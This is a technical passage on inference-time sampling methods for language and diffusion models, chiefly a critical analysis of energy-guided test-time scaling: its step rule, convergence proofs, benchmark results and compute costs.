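Particles already come from the model's own distribution, so multiplying by the probabilities again corresponds roughly to α = 2. The weight depends on both the text and the order in which the sampler fills it in. It has no future factor, so a particle's prospects affect its weight only once they appear in the model's confidence.

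Using four particles instead of one, with answers of up to 256 tokens, raised average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks from 49.3 to 52.1 percent for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9 to 56.4 percent for Dream-7B. Luo and colleagues matched the computation only in a test of general text with the small model MDLM, where their method lowered perplexity from 46.8 to 25.8, compared with 38.6 for best-of-N. But perplexity under another language model favors methods that select predictable text, and the text's variety, measured by entropy, also fell slightly.

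On GSM8K and HumanEval, the particle with the highest confidence was correct most often, and lower-ranked particles were generally less accurate. Early confidence was a weaker guide, since in 28 percent of blocks the particle with the highest weight at the end had not been the leader at the start.

### When likelihood rewards the wrong answer

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper that shares Karan and Du's main title, states the assumption behind power sampling that, among answers to the same prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Karan and Du found support for this in GRPO's answers, which clustered where the original model's likelihood was highest. But the relationship weakens at the highest likelihoods. Ji and colleagues got the best results with α around 4 or 5 and worse ones with 8, and picking the single most likely of 32 answers did worse than power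 sampling. Log-likelihood behaves like the other imperfect rewards in this respect, and α sets how strongly the sampler favors it.

One weakness of using likelihood as the reward is that it scores each wording of an answer separately. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability 0.6, spread evenly over ten wordings, and a wrong answer with probability 0.4 in a single wording. With α = 4, the wrong answer gets more than 99 percent of the power distribution, because 0.4⁴ is far larger than ten times 0.06⁴. Majority voting counts all wordings of an answer together, so it would usually choose the correct one. This may partly explain why voting does so well on mathematics, where many derivations lead to the same result.

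Sharpening also helps some models much less than others. DeepSeek-Math-7B answered 43.0 percent of GPQA questions correctly at temperature 1/4, but between 32 and 37 percent with every version of power sampling. After reinforcement learning, the same model gained only 1.0 point on MATH500 from Scalable Power Sampling. For Qwen3-4B, which was already trained to reason at length, the Markov chain lowered HumanEval accuracy from 46.8 to 45.7 percent. Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes such a model end its reasoning too soon. Power-SMC, which increases the sharpening gradually, reached 50.6 percent.

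The least favorable results come from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which ran the Markov chain with α = 4 on AIME problems using Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the chain solved 10.0 percent, the same as ordinary sampling and less than the 11.1 percent from always taking the most likely token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for taking the most likely token. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can give it a high likelihood even when it doesn't lead to an answer.

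## January 2026: energy-guided test-time scaling, its algorithm and its proof

Energy-guided test-time scaling (ETS), which Li and colleagues released in January 2026, estimates the energy term directly. The model finishes each candidate a few times, and ETS chooses which candidate to keep using the average of exp(reward/λ) over these completions. The basic version needs no twist network, process reward model or second language model. Li and colleagues derived the method for autoregressive and masked diffusion models together and gave a proof of convergence. The algorithm is sound when the reward is a fixed function, but the proof needs repairs, and two of the practical choices break the proof's assumptions.

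### One description for both kinds of model

Both kinds of model can start from a fixed-length answer with every position masked, and fill positions until no masks remain. An autoregressive model fills them from left to right, so after 128 of 512 tokens, positions 129 to 512 are still masked. In a masked diffusion model, the remaining masks can be anywhere, and a rule decides which positions to fill next. For LLaDA, Li and colleagues use the rule that keeps the most probable predictions at each step, with the same number kept every time.

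The only general condition is that the set of masked positions shrinks at every step, which excludes samplers that remask filled positions. A partial text is then any sequence of tokens and masks, and a prefix is a special case.

### Deriving the step rule

The proof of the step rule, Proposition 2 in the paper, imagines the process in reverse. Draw a finished answer $y$ from the tilted distribution and mask random positions in two stages, first to get the partial text $x'$ and then to get $x$, which has more masks. Let $m(x')$ be the probability of choosing the mask positions in $x'$, and let $P(x')$ be the probability that an answer from the reference model has the tokens revealed in $x'$. The probability of arriving at $x'$ is

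$$p^*(x') = m(x') \sum_{y \text{ agrees with } x'} \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z} = \frac{m(x')\, P(x')\, E(x')}{Z}.$$

The second equality splits $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ into the probability of the revealed tokens and the probability of the rest given those tokens. Averaging exp(reward/λ) over the rest gives the energy term. If $m(x \mid x')$ is the probability that further masking turns $x'$ into $x$, Bayes' rule gives

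$$p^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{m(x \mid x')\, p^*(x')}{p^*(x)} = \frac{m(x \mid x')\, m(x')\, P(x')}{m(x)\, P(x)} \cdot \frac{E(x')}{E(x)}.$$

If the reward were constant, the energy terms would cancel, leaving the reference model's own step. The first fraction is therefore $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)$, and the step rule is the same as for prefixes.

This argument assumes that the mask positions don't depend on the tokens, and that the model's completions of $x'$ follow the distribution of finished answers given the revealed tokens, regardless of the order in which the sampler revealed them. Both assumptions hold for an autoregressive model, because its order is fixed and every answer that begins with a prefix was generated from that prefix. Diffusion models can violate both assumptions.

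### When the filling order changes the distribution

Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, gives an exact condition for predictions to agree across orders. For any two masked positions and any tokens *a* and *b*, filling the first position and then the second must give the pair the same probability as the reverse:

$$q(a)\, q(b \mid a) = q(b)\, q(a \mid b).$$

Suppose the network predicts 4 as the first digit of a number with probability 0.5, and then 8 as the second with probability 0.9, so 48 has probability 0.45 in this order. If the network instead predicts the second digit first, giving 8 probability 0.5 and then 4 probability 0.8, the same number has probability 0.40. Kim proves that a perfect model trained with random masks meets the condition, but sees no architectural reason for a real network to meet it exactly. Similarly, *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion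 Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that order doesn't matter for a perfect model that fills one position at a time, but that an imperfect model accumulates different errors along different orders.

*CONTESTS* (2024) compared the probabilities that language models give to short spans of words under different orders and found inconsistencies in every model it examined. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice answers with LLaDA-8B under two filling rules. Average accuracy over six tasks was 56.8 percent when the network first filled the positions it was most confident about and 58.5 percent when it filled them from left to right. They conclude that one trained network defines a family of distributions, one for each filling rule. According to *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), existing decoders differ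 almost only in the order in which they fill positions.

Choosing positions by confidence can also violate the first assumption, even with a perfect network. Suppose two positions are independent. The first should be *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with 0.1, and the second *c* with 0.8 and *d* with 0.2. The sampler draws both tokens, keeps the one with the higher probability, masks the other position and draws it again. Since 0.1 is lower than either probability at the second position, the sampler always discards a *b* on the first draw. A finished answer therefore begins with *b* only if the sampler draws *b* twice, which happens 1 percent of the time, although *b* should appear there 10 percent of the time. The proof equates the probability of reaching the state "*a*, mask" with the probability that a finished answer begins with *a*, but here the first is 90 percent and the second is 99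 percent.

The step rule holds without either assumption. The derivation can use the sampler's actual runs, from the fully masked text to the finished answer, instead of an imagined masking process. If we multiply the probability of each run by exp(reward/λ)/Z, the new probabilities of the runs that end in a particular answer $y$ add up to $p^*(y)$. If each step of the sampler depends only on the current partial text, summing over everything that can happen after $x'$ gives the average of exp(reward/λ) over the sampler's own completions of $x'$. With that average as $E(x')$, the same rule follows for any filling rule and any network, consistent or not. The reference distribution then depends on the network, the filling rule and the sampling temperature, so changing any of them changes the target.

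### The algorithm

ETS divides an answer into *I* blocks and repeats the following guidance step for each:

1. The reference model writes M candidates for the next block, all continuing the current partial text.
2. It completes each candidate K times, and the reward function scores the finished answers.
3. The estimate for each candidate is the average of exp(reward/λ) over its K completions.
4. The sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to its estimate. It discards the other candidates and all the completions.

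The weights contain no reference probabilities because the candidates already come from the reference model. At the last guidance step, the candidates are finished answers, so their energy terms are exp(reward/λ).

For GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model, Li and colleagues used *λ* = 0.1, *M* = 15, *K* = 3 and *I* = 4, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The first guidance step therefore generates 15 blocks of 128 tokens and 45 completions of up to 384 tokens each, and keeps one block. In the notes to their code, Li and colleagues recommend *K* = 3 for most cases. For autoregressive models, the user sets the block length instead of *I*, which equals the maximum answer length divided by the block length.

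With a single guidance step, the M candidates are whole answers and ETS is soft best-of-N. It becomes best-of-N as λ approaches zero, because the highest-reward answer gets all the weight. With several guidance steps, the intermediate choices stay probabilistic even when λ is tiny. For a yes-or-no reward, a candidate that succeeds with probability *s* has an energy term of about $s\,e^{1/\lambda}$. The factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ cancels when the sampler compares two candidates, so a candidate with three times the chance of success gets three times the weight.

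### One survivor instead of many

ETS resembles SMC, but it keeps one partial text at each guidance step instead of a population. All M candidates have the same parent, so the parent's energy term cancels and the sampler does not need a ratio of new to old estimates. Drawing fresh candidates also avoids near-identical particles within a step. As in SMC, the sampler cannot recover a good beginning after discarding it.

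Because ETS keeps only one survivor, its final step compares only answers that share a beginning. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore remain, whereas in SMC they cancel along each text. Suppose a faulty estimator gives openings A and B of the two-opening example the same value. Even with unlimited candidates, ETS chooses A 80 percent of the time, as the reference model does. Its last step then selects a correct answer with probability 0.53 after A and 0.94 after B, which gives an overall probability of 0.61. SMC with the same estimator approaches the correct value of 0.71, because its last step compares answers from both openings.

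Random error is less harmful than systematic error. ETS draws new completions for every candidate, so if the estimates are right on average, their noise cancels out as M grows, even with K = 1. Systematic error remains and can accumulate over the guidance steps. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that errors do not accumulate when the faulty estimates are exactly the energy terms of some other reward, in which case the sampler follows that reward's tilted distribution. For other errors, they propose backtracking, a random walk that can add a piece of text or erase the latest one. In the long run, its finished answers follow the target distribution even if the intermediate estimates are imperfect.

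### Flipping a house

Li and colleagues print one run in full, which shows what the weights do in practice. LLaDA-8B-Instruct had to calculate Josh's profit in a GSM8K problem. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the house's value by 150 percent. The expected solution adds $120,000 to the original value, giving $200,000, and subtracts the total cost of $130,000 to get $70,000.

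The run used five candidates per guidance step and three completions per candidate. No answer key was available to the sampler, so the reward was 1 for a completion whose final answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a match has weight e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and a mismatch has weight 1. The estimate for a candidate is therefore

| Matching completions out of three | Estimated energy term |
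|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7,343 |
| 2 | 14,685 |
| 3 | 22,026 |

The probability of choosing a candidate is nearly proportional to its number of matches, and a candidate with no matches has almost no chance of being chosen if any other candidate has a match. The next table shows the run.

| Guidance step | Matches for candidates 1 to 5 | Chosen | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 67% |
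| 2 | 3, 1, 3, 0, 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0, 3, 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 20% each |

The crucial choice came at the third step. Candidates 2 and 3 took the new value of the house to be 150 percent of the old one, or 120,000, and none of their completions reached the majority answer. Candidate 4 added 150 percent to the old value, and all three of its completions gave the answer 70,000. After that step the answer was fixed, so the guidance had no further effect.

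The first step succeeded partly by luck. The vote compared answers as strings, so "120,000" and the same number with a dollar sign counted separately and got two votes each, while "70000" won with three. If the program had recognized the first two as the same number, 120,000 would have won four votes to three. Candidates 3 and 4 would then have shared almost all the weight, and the candidate that led to the correct answer would have had almost no chance.

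### A reward that depends on a vote

The estimate of the energy term is unbiased if the reward of a completion depends only on that completion. Under majority voting, the reward also depends on all the other completions. Li and colleagues count votes over all M × K new answers and a cache of answers from earlier guidance steps, so changing one candidate's completions can change the rewards of another candidate's completions.

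This dependence inflates the apparent success rate. If a model gives two answers equally often, each has a long-run share of 0.5, but the winner among three completions has at least two votes and an average share of 0.75. Among 15 completions, the average is still 0.60. This inflation does not generally cancel when the sampler compares candidates, because it can differ between them. A candidate that happens to produce several copies of an answer helps make that answer the winner.

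To justify the vote, Li and colleagues prove that its error falls exponentially with the number of answers. If the correct answer has probability *p* and every wrong answer has a lower one, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

$$\sum_a \exp\left(-\frac{N(p - q_a)^2}{2}\right),$$

where N is the number of votes and $q_a$ is the probability of the wrong answer *a*. With probabilities of 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, that wrong answer contributes 0.74 to the bound at N = 15 and 0.02 at N = 200. A single guidance step is therefore too small for the bound to help much.

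The cache adds votes, but the proof also requires the answers to be independent samples from a single distribution. After the first guidance step, every new answer comes from completing text that earlier votes selected. An early mistake can reinforce itself, because the sampler favors candidates that lead to the wrong answer, and their completions add more votes for it. Because the majority changes during the run, the reward changes too, so there is no single tilted distribution for the whole run.

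A separate batch of answers, drawn before the search and used only for the vote, would remove both statistical problems. Given the winner of that vote, the reward would be fixed and the estimates unbiased. The sampler would still target the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

### The convergence bounds

Li and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and never more than 1. Proposition 3 assumes that every estimate is within ε of the true energy term and that rewards lie between −D and D. It then bounds the distance between the output of ETS and the tilted distribution by

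$$I\left(\frac{2\varepsilon + h}{Z - \varepsilon - h} + \varepsilon\right), \qquad h = \frac{e^{D/\lambda} - e^{-D/\lambda}}{2} \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}}.$$

The proof compares ETS with an exact sampler one guidance step at a time. If two samplers start a step with different distributions and then follow the same rule, the distance between their distributions cannot grow. Each step therefore adds at most its own error, and the total grows in proportion to *I*. Errors in the estimates enter the bound through ε, and the error from using a limited number of candidates enters through *h*. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order I/√M + Iε.

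Theorem 1 covers sampled estimates, including those computed from a small model's completions with importance weights. If the likelihood ratio $p_{\mathrm{ref}}/p_{\mathrm{small}}$ is at most a constant *L*, the estimation error is of order 1/√K, and the total error becomes I/√M + I/√K. These rates are asymptotic in M and K, with constants that depend exponentially on D/λ.

Those constants make the bounds useless at the settings Li and colleagues used. Proposition 3 uses ε for both the error of the estimates and the probability that the average over candidates is unusually far off, so the bound would be infinite if the estimates were perfect (ε = 0). Using a separate symbol δ for the probability fixes this and gives the most favorable reading of the bound.

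Take λ = 0.1, M = 15 and I = 4, with D = 1 and perfect estimates. For the total to be below 1, each of the four steps has to contribute less than 0.25, so δ has to be below 0.25. Then *h* is at least

$$11{,}013 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{15}\log 8} \approx 5{,}800.$$

Even if every answer were correct, Z would be only 22,026, and h/(Z − h) would be about 0.36. The bound is therefore greater than 1 for every δ, which makes it uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, reducing the bound to 0.5 requires about 700 candidates per guidance step.

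Theorem 1 is even weaker because it adds a failure term. For K = 3 and L = 1, this term falls below 1 only if ε is more than about 15,000. With an energy term of at most 22,026, the rest of the bound is above 17 when ε is that large.

### One constant for every step

The proof has another gap. It uses a lemma stating that the average energy term of the M candidates is close to the constant Z (*C* in Li and colleagues' notation) at every guidance step. But the candidates continue the current partial text $x$, so their average is $E(x)$ by the recursion for the energy term. $E(x)$ equals Z only at the first step, when $x$ is fully masked. In the two-opening example, Z is 2.8, but the average is 1.9 after opening A and 6.4 after B.

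The difference matters most after a bad beginning. If the model is right 60 percent of the time overall, Z is about 13,200 at λ = 0.1. If only one in a thousand completions of a partial text succeeds, the energy term for that text is about 23. Replacing Z with 23 in the denominator of the bound makes it negative, so the argument no longer holds for that text.

A single constant becomes legitimate again after averaging over the right distribution. At any guidance step, the tilted distribution gives the partial text $x$ the probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)E(x)/Z$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the reference sampler reaches $x$. Therefore

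$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\left[\frac{1}{E(x)}\right] = \sum_x \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,E(x)}{Z} \cdot \frac{1}{E(x)} = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

Partial texts with a low energy term are proportionally rare under the target distribution. Li and colleagues average over the texts that ETS produces, where this relation fails. This gap in the proof can be closed, because the comparison of samplers works equally well if each step starts from texts drawn from the target.

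### Likelihood ratios for a diffusion model

The small-model variant, ETS-IS, takes its completions from a faster sampler and multiplies exp(reward/λ) by the likelihood ratio. For Qwen3-8B, the faster sampler is Qwen3-1.7B, and one run of each model gives the completion's probability under that model. LLaDA has no smaller version, so Li and colleagues accelerate it with Fast-dLLM, which reuses earlier internal results and fills every position where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Fast-dLLM uses the same network with a different filling rule, and some of the predictions change.

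A ratio between two such samplers can be meaningful because it would correct the mismatches that come from filling several positions at once. In the earlier example of 48 and 57, a sampler that fills both digits independently writes 48 half as often as one that fills them in turn, so the correct ratio is 2 for 48 and 0 for 47, which is impossible.

Li and colleagues give the ratio as a general formula but don't define its two likelihoods for a filling order that depends on confidence. Turok and colleagues show that such a likelihood can be computed exactly if the next positions are a fixed function of the revealed tokens, because only one filling order can then produce a given text. The program can replay that order, reveal the true tokens and multiply their probabilities. This takes as many network runs as generating the text with the same rule. The fast sampler can record its own probability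 as it generates the text, but computing the reference probability would use up the time it saved.

If the sampler draws tokens first and keeps the most probable draws, the positions it fills depend on chance as well as on the tokens already revealed. Many orders can then lead to the same text, and the text's likelihood is a sum over all of them. An answer of *n* tokens has more than *n*! possible orders, so computing the exact ratio is infeasible. Substituting the likelihood along a single order, for example, does not in general make the estimate unbiased, and such errors do not disappear as M or K grows.

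### A bound that survives

For a fixed reward and unbiased estimates, the argument that Verdun and colleagues used for soft best-of-N gives a more useful guarantee. Treat a candidate and its K completions as one sample whose weight is the estimated energy term. Let $v_i$ be the relative variance of this weight among the possible candidates at guidance step *i*. Their bound applies to each step, and the divergences of the steps add up, so the output distribution $q$ of ETS satisfies

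$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) \le \sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{v_i}{M}\right)\right] \le I \log\left(1 + \frac{w_{\max}/Z - 1}{M}\right),$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of exp(reward/λ). The last step uses the identity for the average of 1/E(x). For completions from a small model, $w_{\max}$ has to be multiplied by *L*.

With the same settings and a 60 percent success rate, the bound is 0.17 nats, which limits the total variation distance to 0.29. At a 10 percent success rate, the bound is 1.9 nats, which guarantees very little. For any fixed K, the bound goes to zero as M grows, so convergence does not require increasing the number of completions per candidate.

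This result covers autoregressive models with either source of completions, as long as *L* is finite. It also covers diffusion models that complete candidates with the reference sampler itself. The reward can be a program that runs tests or a trained reward model. The result does not cover the majority vote as Li and colleagues implement it, or the Fast-dLLM variant without a well-defined ratio.

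For the prompt with five independent problems, the first form of the bound also shows that noise has the largest effect at the first guidance step. With guidance after each problem, 15 candidates per step and exact energy terms, the bound is 0.5 nats, compared with 2.3 for soft best-of-15 on whole answers. With three completions per candidate, it rises to 2.8, so the guarantee is worse than with no intermediate guidance. Nearly half of that comes from the first step, where each completion still has four problems to solve and the weights are most uneven.

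## What energy-guided test-time scaling gained, and at what cost

Li and colleagues tested ETS on two autoregressive models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct. ETS had the highest average accuracy with all three, but at some settings it could generate as many tokens as 360 full answers to return one. Much of its lead over simpler methods came from one benchmark, where its lead nearly vanished when longer answers were allowed.

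### Scores on four benchmarks

Each method returned one answer per problem on MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. The Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode, which skips their long reasoning, and were limited to 512 tokens of output. ETS used λ = 0.1 and rewarded agreement with the majority answer. With that reward, best-of-N returns the most common answer, so it is the same as majority voting.

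To compare with reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained both Qwen3 models with GRPO for 205 steps on the MATH dataset. For LLaDA they used LLaDA-1.5, a version that its developers had trained further on preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent and time as a multiple of the time for a single answer, measured on four Nvidia H20 GPUs. ETS-IS is the variant that takes its completions from a faster sampler.

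| Model | Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Single answer | 37.2 | 69.3 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 43.98 | 1 |
| | Best-of-N | 58.8 | 81.6 | 27.8 | 39.6 | 51.70 | 3.47 |
| | ETS | 60.4 | 81.9 | 29.8 | 47.0 | 54.76 | 7.18 |
| | GRPO | 52.8 | 71.6 | 25.3 | 42.7 | 48.08 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answer | 60.0 | 89.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 60.57 | 1 |
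| | Beam search | 61.2 | 89.5 | 32.8 | 69.5 | 63.25 | 1.99 |
| | Best-of-N | 65.2 | 94.1 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 66.31 | 5.16 |
| | Power sampling | 70.8 | – | 28.8 | 71.9 | – | 41.8 |
| | ETS | 72.4 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 69.34 | 7.35 |
| | ETS-IS | 66.2 | 91.8 | 38.9 | 68.9 | 66.45 | 5.26 |
| | GRPO | 69.2 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 65.9 | 65.98 | 1 |
| LLaDA-8B | Single answer | 42.2 | 80.4 | 28.3 | 36.0 | 46.71 | 1 |
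| | Best-of-N | 44.2 | 85.8 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 48.90 | 17.4 |
| | ETS | 45.6 | 86.0 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 51.01 | 30.6 |
| | ETS-IS | 43.8 | 85.8 | 28.8 | 39.0 | 49.36 | 16.1 |
| | LLaDA-1.5 | 40.2 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 39.6 | 46.40 | 1 |

The four ETS scores for Qwen3-8B average 69.09, not the printed 69.34, and two of the printed best-of-N averages are off by about 0.2 points. Correcting these errors doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

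With Qwen3-8B, ETS led majority voting by 2.8 points. About two-thirds of that lead came from MATH500 and the rest from HumanEval, while the two methods were level on GSM8K and GPQA. The lead would have a standard error of about 1.9 points if the two methods' errors were independent, but the real figure is probably smaller because both methods were tested on the same problems. The GPQA scores are not very informative, because guessing among four options gives 25 percent and the scoring program took the first capital letter in the response as the answer.

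Li and colleagues set M, K, I and the sampling temperature separately for each benchmark, with temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. They reported the best accuracy they found within a time limit, which tends to be too high because the scores are noisy. They tuned best-of-N the same way but left the single-answer baseline at its developers' settings, so the tuning favors every sampling method over that baseline.

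ETS also beat GRPO on both Qwen3 models, but so did majority voting. Li and colleagues did not test the natural competitor, majority voting over the GRPO model's answers. Voting might help a GRPO model less than it helps the reference model. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning scales poorly under majority voting because training makes the answers less varied.

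One GRPO run on one dataset is also a limited basis for comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was given supervised training on 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 percent depending on which dataset the examples came from. The choice of data could matter for GRPO too. For LLaDA, the comparison is even less informative because LLaDA-1.5 had a lower average than the model it was trained from.

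### Counting the tokens

The number of tokens follows from the algorithm. Let *d* be the maximum answer length, so that each of the I blocks has d/I tokens. At guidance step *i*, the model writes M candidate blocks and then K completions of each, which fill the remaining d − id/I tokens. Over all the steps, this comes to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{I} M\left[\frac{d}{I} + K\left(d - \frac{id}{I}\right)\right] = M d\left(1 + \frac{(I-1)K}{2}\right).$$

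Dividing the token count by *d* gives the equivalent number of full-length answers, M(1 + (I − 1)K/2). For M = 15, K = 3 and I = 8, this is 15 × 11.5 = 172.5. Completions account for 10.5 of the 11.5, so the sampler scores and then discards more than 90 percent of the tokens.

With Qwen3-8B, ETS could generate up to the equivalent of between 82.5 full-length answers on GSM8K and 230 on HumanEval, while best-of-N drew 30 or 50. ETS could therefore generate 2.3 to 5.8 times as many tokens as the voting method it beat. Both methods used fewer tokens in practice because many answers ended before the length limit.

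### Elapsed time and who pays for the rest

On GPQA, Qwen3-8B took only 5.7 times as long to generate the 172.5 answers' worth of tokens as to generate a single answer, because 45 completions running in parallel share the loading of the model's parameters. The guidance steps still have to run one after another. Setting M and K to 1 in the formula gives the length of the longest chain of tokens, 1 + (I − 1)/2, which is 4.5 answers for I = 8 and only 1 for best-of-N. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) reports total tokens to measure compute and, separately, sequential tokens to measure delay.

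LLaDA gains much less from batching. It processes every position of the answer at each step, so even one answer keeps the processor busy. With M = 10, K = 1 and I = 4 on GSM8K, ETS took 30.9 times as long as generating a single answer, more than the 25 times expected from the token count.

The small time multiples for Qwen3 depend on a slow baseline. In a separate test on eight GPUs, Li and colleagues timed all 500 MATH500 problems:

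| Method | Answers' worth of tokens | Time | Multiple of single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 15 min 7 s | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 50 | 37 min 26 s | 2.5 |
| ETS | 115 | 62 min 32 s | 4.1 |
| ETS-IS | 82.5 | 43 min 35 s | 2.9 |

On four GPUs, the multiples for the same benchmark and token counts were 6.1, 9.9 and 5.9. The ratio between methods changed less, with ETS taking 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as best-of-50 in both sets of measurements. All these runs used a scheduler that gives a GPU new work as soon as it is free, which shortened the ETS run by 33 percent and the single-answer run by 2.5 percent.

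In the eight-GPU test, each GPU spent about 14.5 seconds on a single answer of at most 512 tokens, so it generated no more than 35 tokens per second. By the same calculation, ETS generated up to 980 per second. The single-answer run must have left most of the hardware's capacity idle, and ETS used that capacity. A busy commercial server already uses it to answer other users' questions, so the extra tokens would displace paying work. The cost of ETS on MATH500 would then be closer to 115 times that of a single answer than to 4 times.

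If the provider charges by the token, the user pays for this difference. Otherwise the provider absorbs it in electricity and lost capacity. Tuning takes further computation. *ATEST* (2026), which adapts test-time computation to a server's load, compared a version calibrated in advance with one that learned while answering. For the same 2,000 questions, the calibrated version used about 48 times as much energy, nearly all of it before the first question. The reported times for ETS exclude the search for good settings. GRPO also needs a lot of computation up front, but each answer afterward takes a single pass, so training uses less computation overall once the model answers enough questions under the same reward.

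### Candidates, completions and guidance steps

Li and colleagues varied the settings for Qwen3-8B on HumanEval and for LLaDA on 200 GSM8K problems. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, and adding candidates helped more than adding completions, though both use about the same number of extra tokens. Starting from M = 10 candidates, K = 3 completions and I = 8, doubling M raises the token count from 115 to 230, and doubling K raises it to 220. A likely reason is that new candidates give the sampler more text to choose from, whereas more completions only make its estimates for existing candidates more accurate.

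The paper recommends K = 3 but used K = 1 for LLaDA on MATH500 and GSM8K. With only one completion per candidate, a candidate's weight is 22,026 if that completion matched the majority and 1 if it didn't, so the sampler in effect picks at random among the candidates that matched.

More guidance steps also raised accuracy, but computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With M = 15 and K = 3, going from four steps to eight raises the count from 82.5 to 172.5. Li and colleagues suggest using four or eight steps. On HumanEval, the simpler methods got worse with very many samples while ETS did not, and Li and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the reward.

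### Room to finish the answer

The length limit matters more than any of these settings for the comparison with majority voting. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500.

| Maximum tokens | Single answer | Best-of-N | ETS | ETS-IS | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 56.0 |
| 512 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| 1,024 | 67.2 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 77.0 |

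ETS's lead over best-of-N fell from 7.2 points at 512 tokens to 0.6 points at 1,024, or three problems out of 500. GRPO moved slightly ahead of ETS while using a fraction of the computation.

Single answers improved by 7.2 points when the limit doubled from 512 to 1,024 tokens, so many must have been cut off at 512. A completion that stops before its final answer cannot match the majority answer. ETS therefore favors openings that leave enough room to finish, while best-of-N can only choose among the answers that happened to fit. Some of the gain at 512 tokens probably came from shorter solutions rather than better reasoning. If the MATH500 scores at 1,024 tokens replace those at 512 and the other benchmarks are unchanged, ETS's average lead over best-of-N drops from 2.8 points to 1.1.

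Li and colleagues kept the 512-token limit because longer answers improved scores little on most benchmarks. On HumanEval, ETS solved 117 of the 164 problems with 512 tokens and 110 with 1,024, while best-of-N fell from 110 to 102. Allowing more tokens shouldn't make a correct program wrong, so these drops fairly indicate how much the scores vary by chance. ETS stayed ahead of best-of-N at all three lengths tested.

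### Agreement with the majority as a reward

Majority agreement needs no answer key or trained reward model. To measure how much accuracy it loses, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with five rewards. A single answer was correct 89.39 percent of the time.

| Reward | Best-of-N | ETS | ETS-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 88.48 | 88.70 | 88.40 |
| Low entropy of the predictions | 90.30 | 89.54 | 88.93 |
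| Self-certainty (distance of the predictions from uniform) | 90.07 | 89.46 | 88.93 |
| Agreement with the majority | 94.09 | 94.22 | 91.81 |
| True reward, from the answer key | 98.10 | 97.57 | 95.00 |

The first three rewards measure how confident the model is in its own tokens, and none of them changed accuracy by more than a point. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, their values for correct and incorrect answers largely overlapped, while majority agreement clearly separated the two groups. The fixed λ of 0.1 may also have hurt these rewards with ETS. Two answers that differ by 0.05 in average log-probability get weights that differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 22,026 when one answer agrees with the majority and the other doesn't. But best-of-N, which in principle does not depend on λ, did no better with them.

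On GSM8K, ETS gained 3.4 points of accuracy when the true reward replaced the vote, but it beat best-of-N by only 0.1 points when both used the vote. The reward therefore limited accuracy much more than the search did. Under the vote, a better search finds the model's most common answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong.

With the true reward, best-of-N did better than ETS: at least one of its 30 independent answers was correct for 98.10 percent of problems. ETS did worse, even though it could generate nearly three times as many tokens, because it commits to one beginning and discards all its completions, including any already scored as correct. When a program can check answers reliably, returning the first completion that passes is simpler.

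### Completions from a smaller model

In ETS-IS, Qwen3-8B writes the candidates and Qwen3-1.7B completes them. On the four main benchmarks, ETS-IS averaged 66.45 percent, about the same as best-of-N's 66.31, and took about as long. On GSM8K, where ETS and ETS-IS used the same values of M, K and I, using the small model reduced the time multiple only from 6.2 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

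The vote explains part of this loss. Importance weights correct the average of exp(reward/λ) for a given reward, but the vote that decides which answer is rewarded counts every answer equally. Until the last guidance step, all the votes come from the weaker model's completions. ETS-IS also trailed ETS by 2.6 points with the true reward, so the vote is not the only problem.

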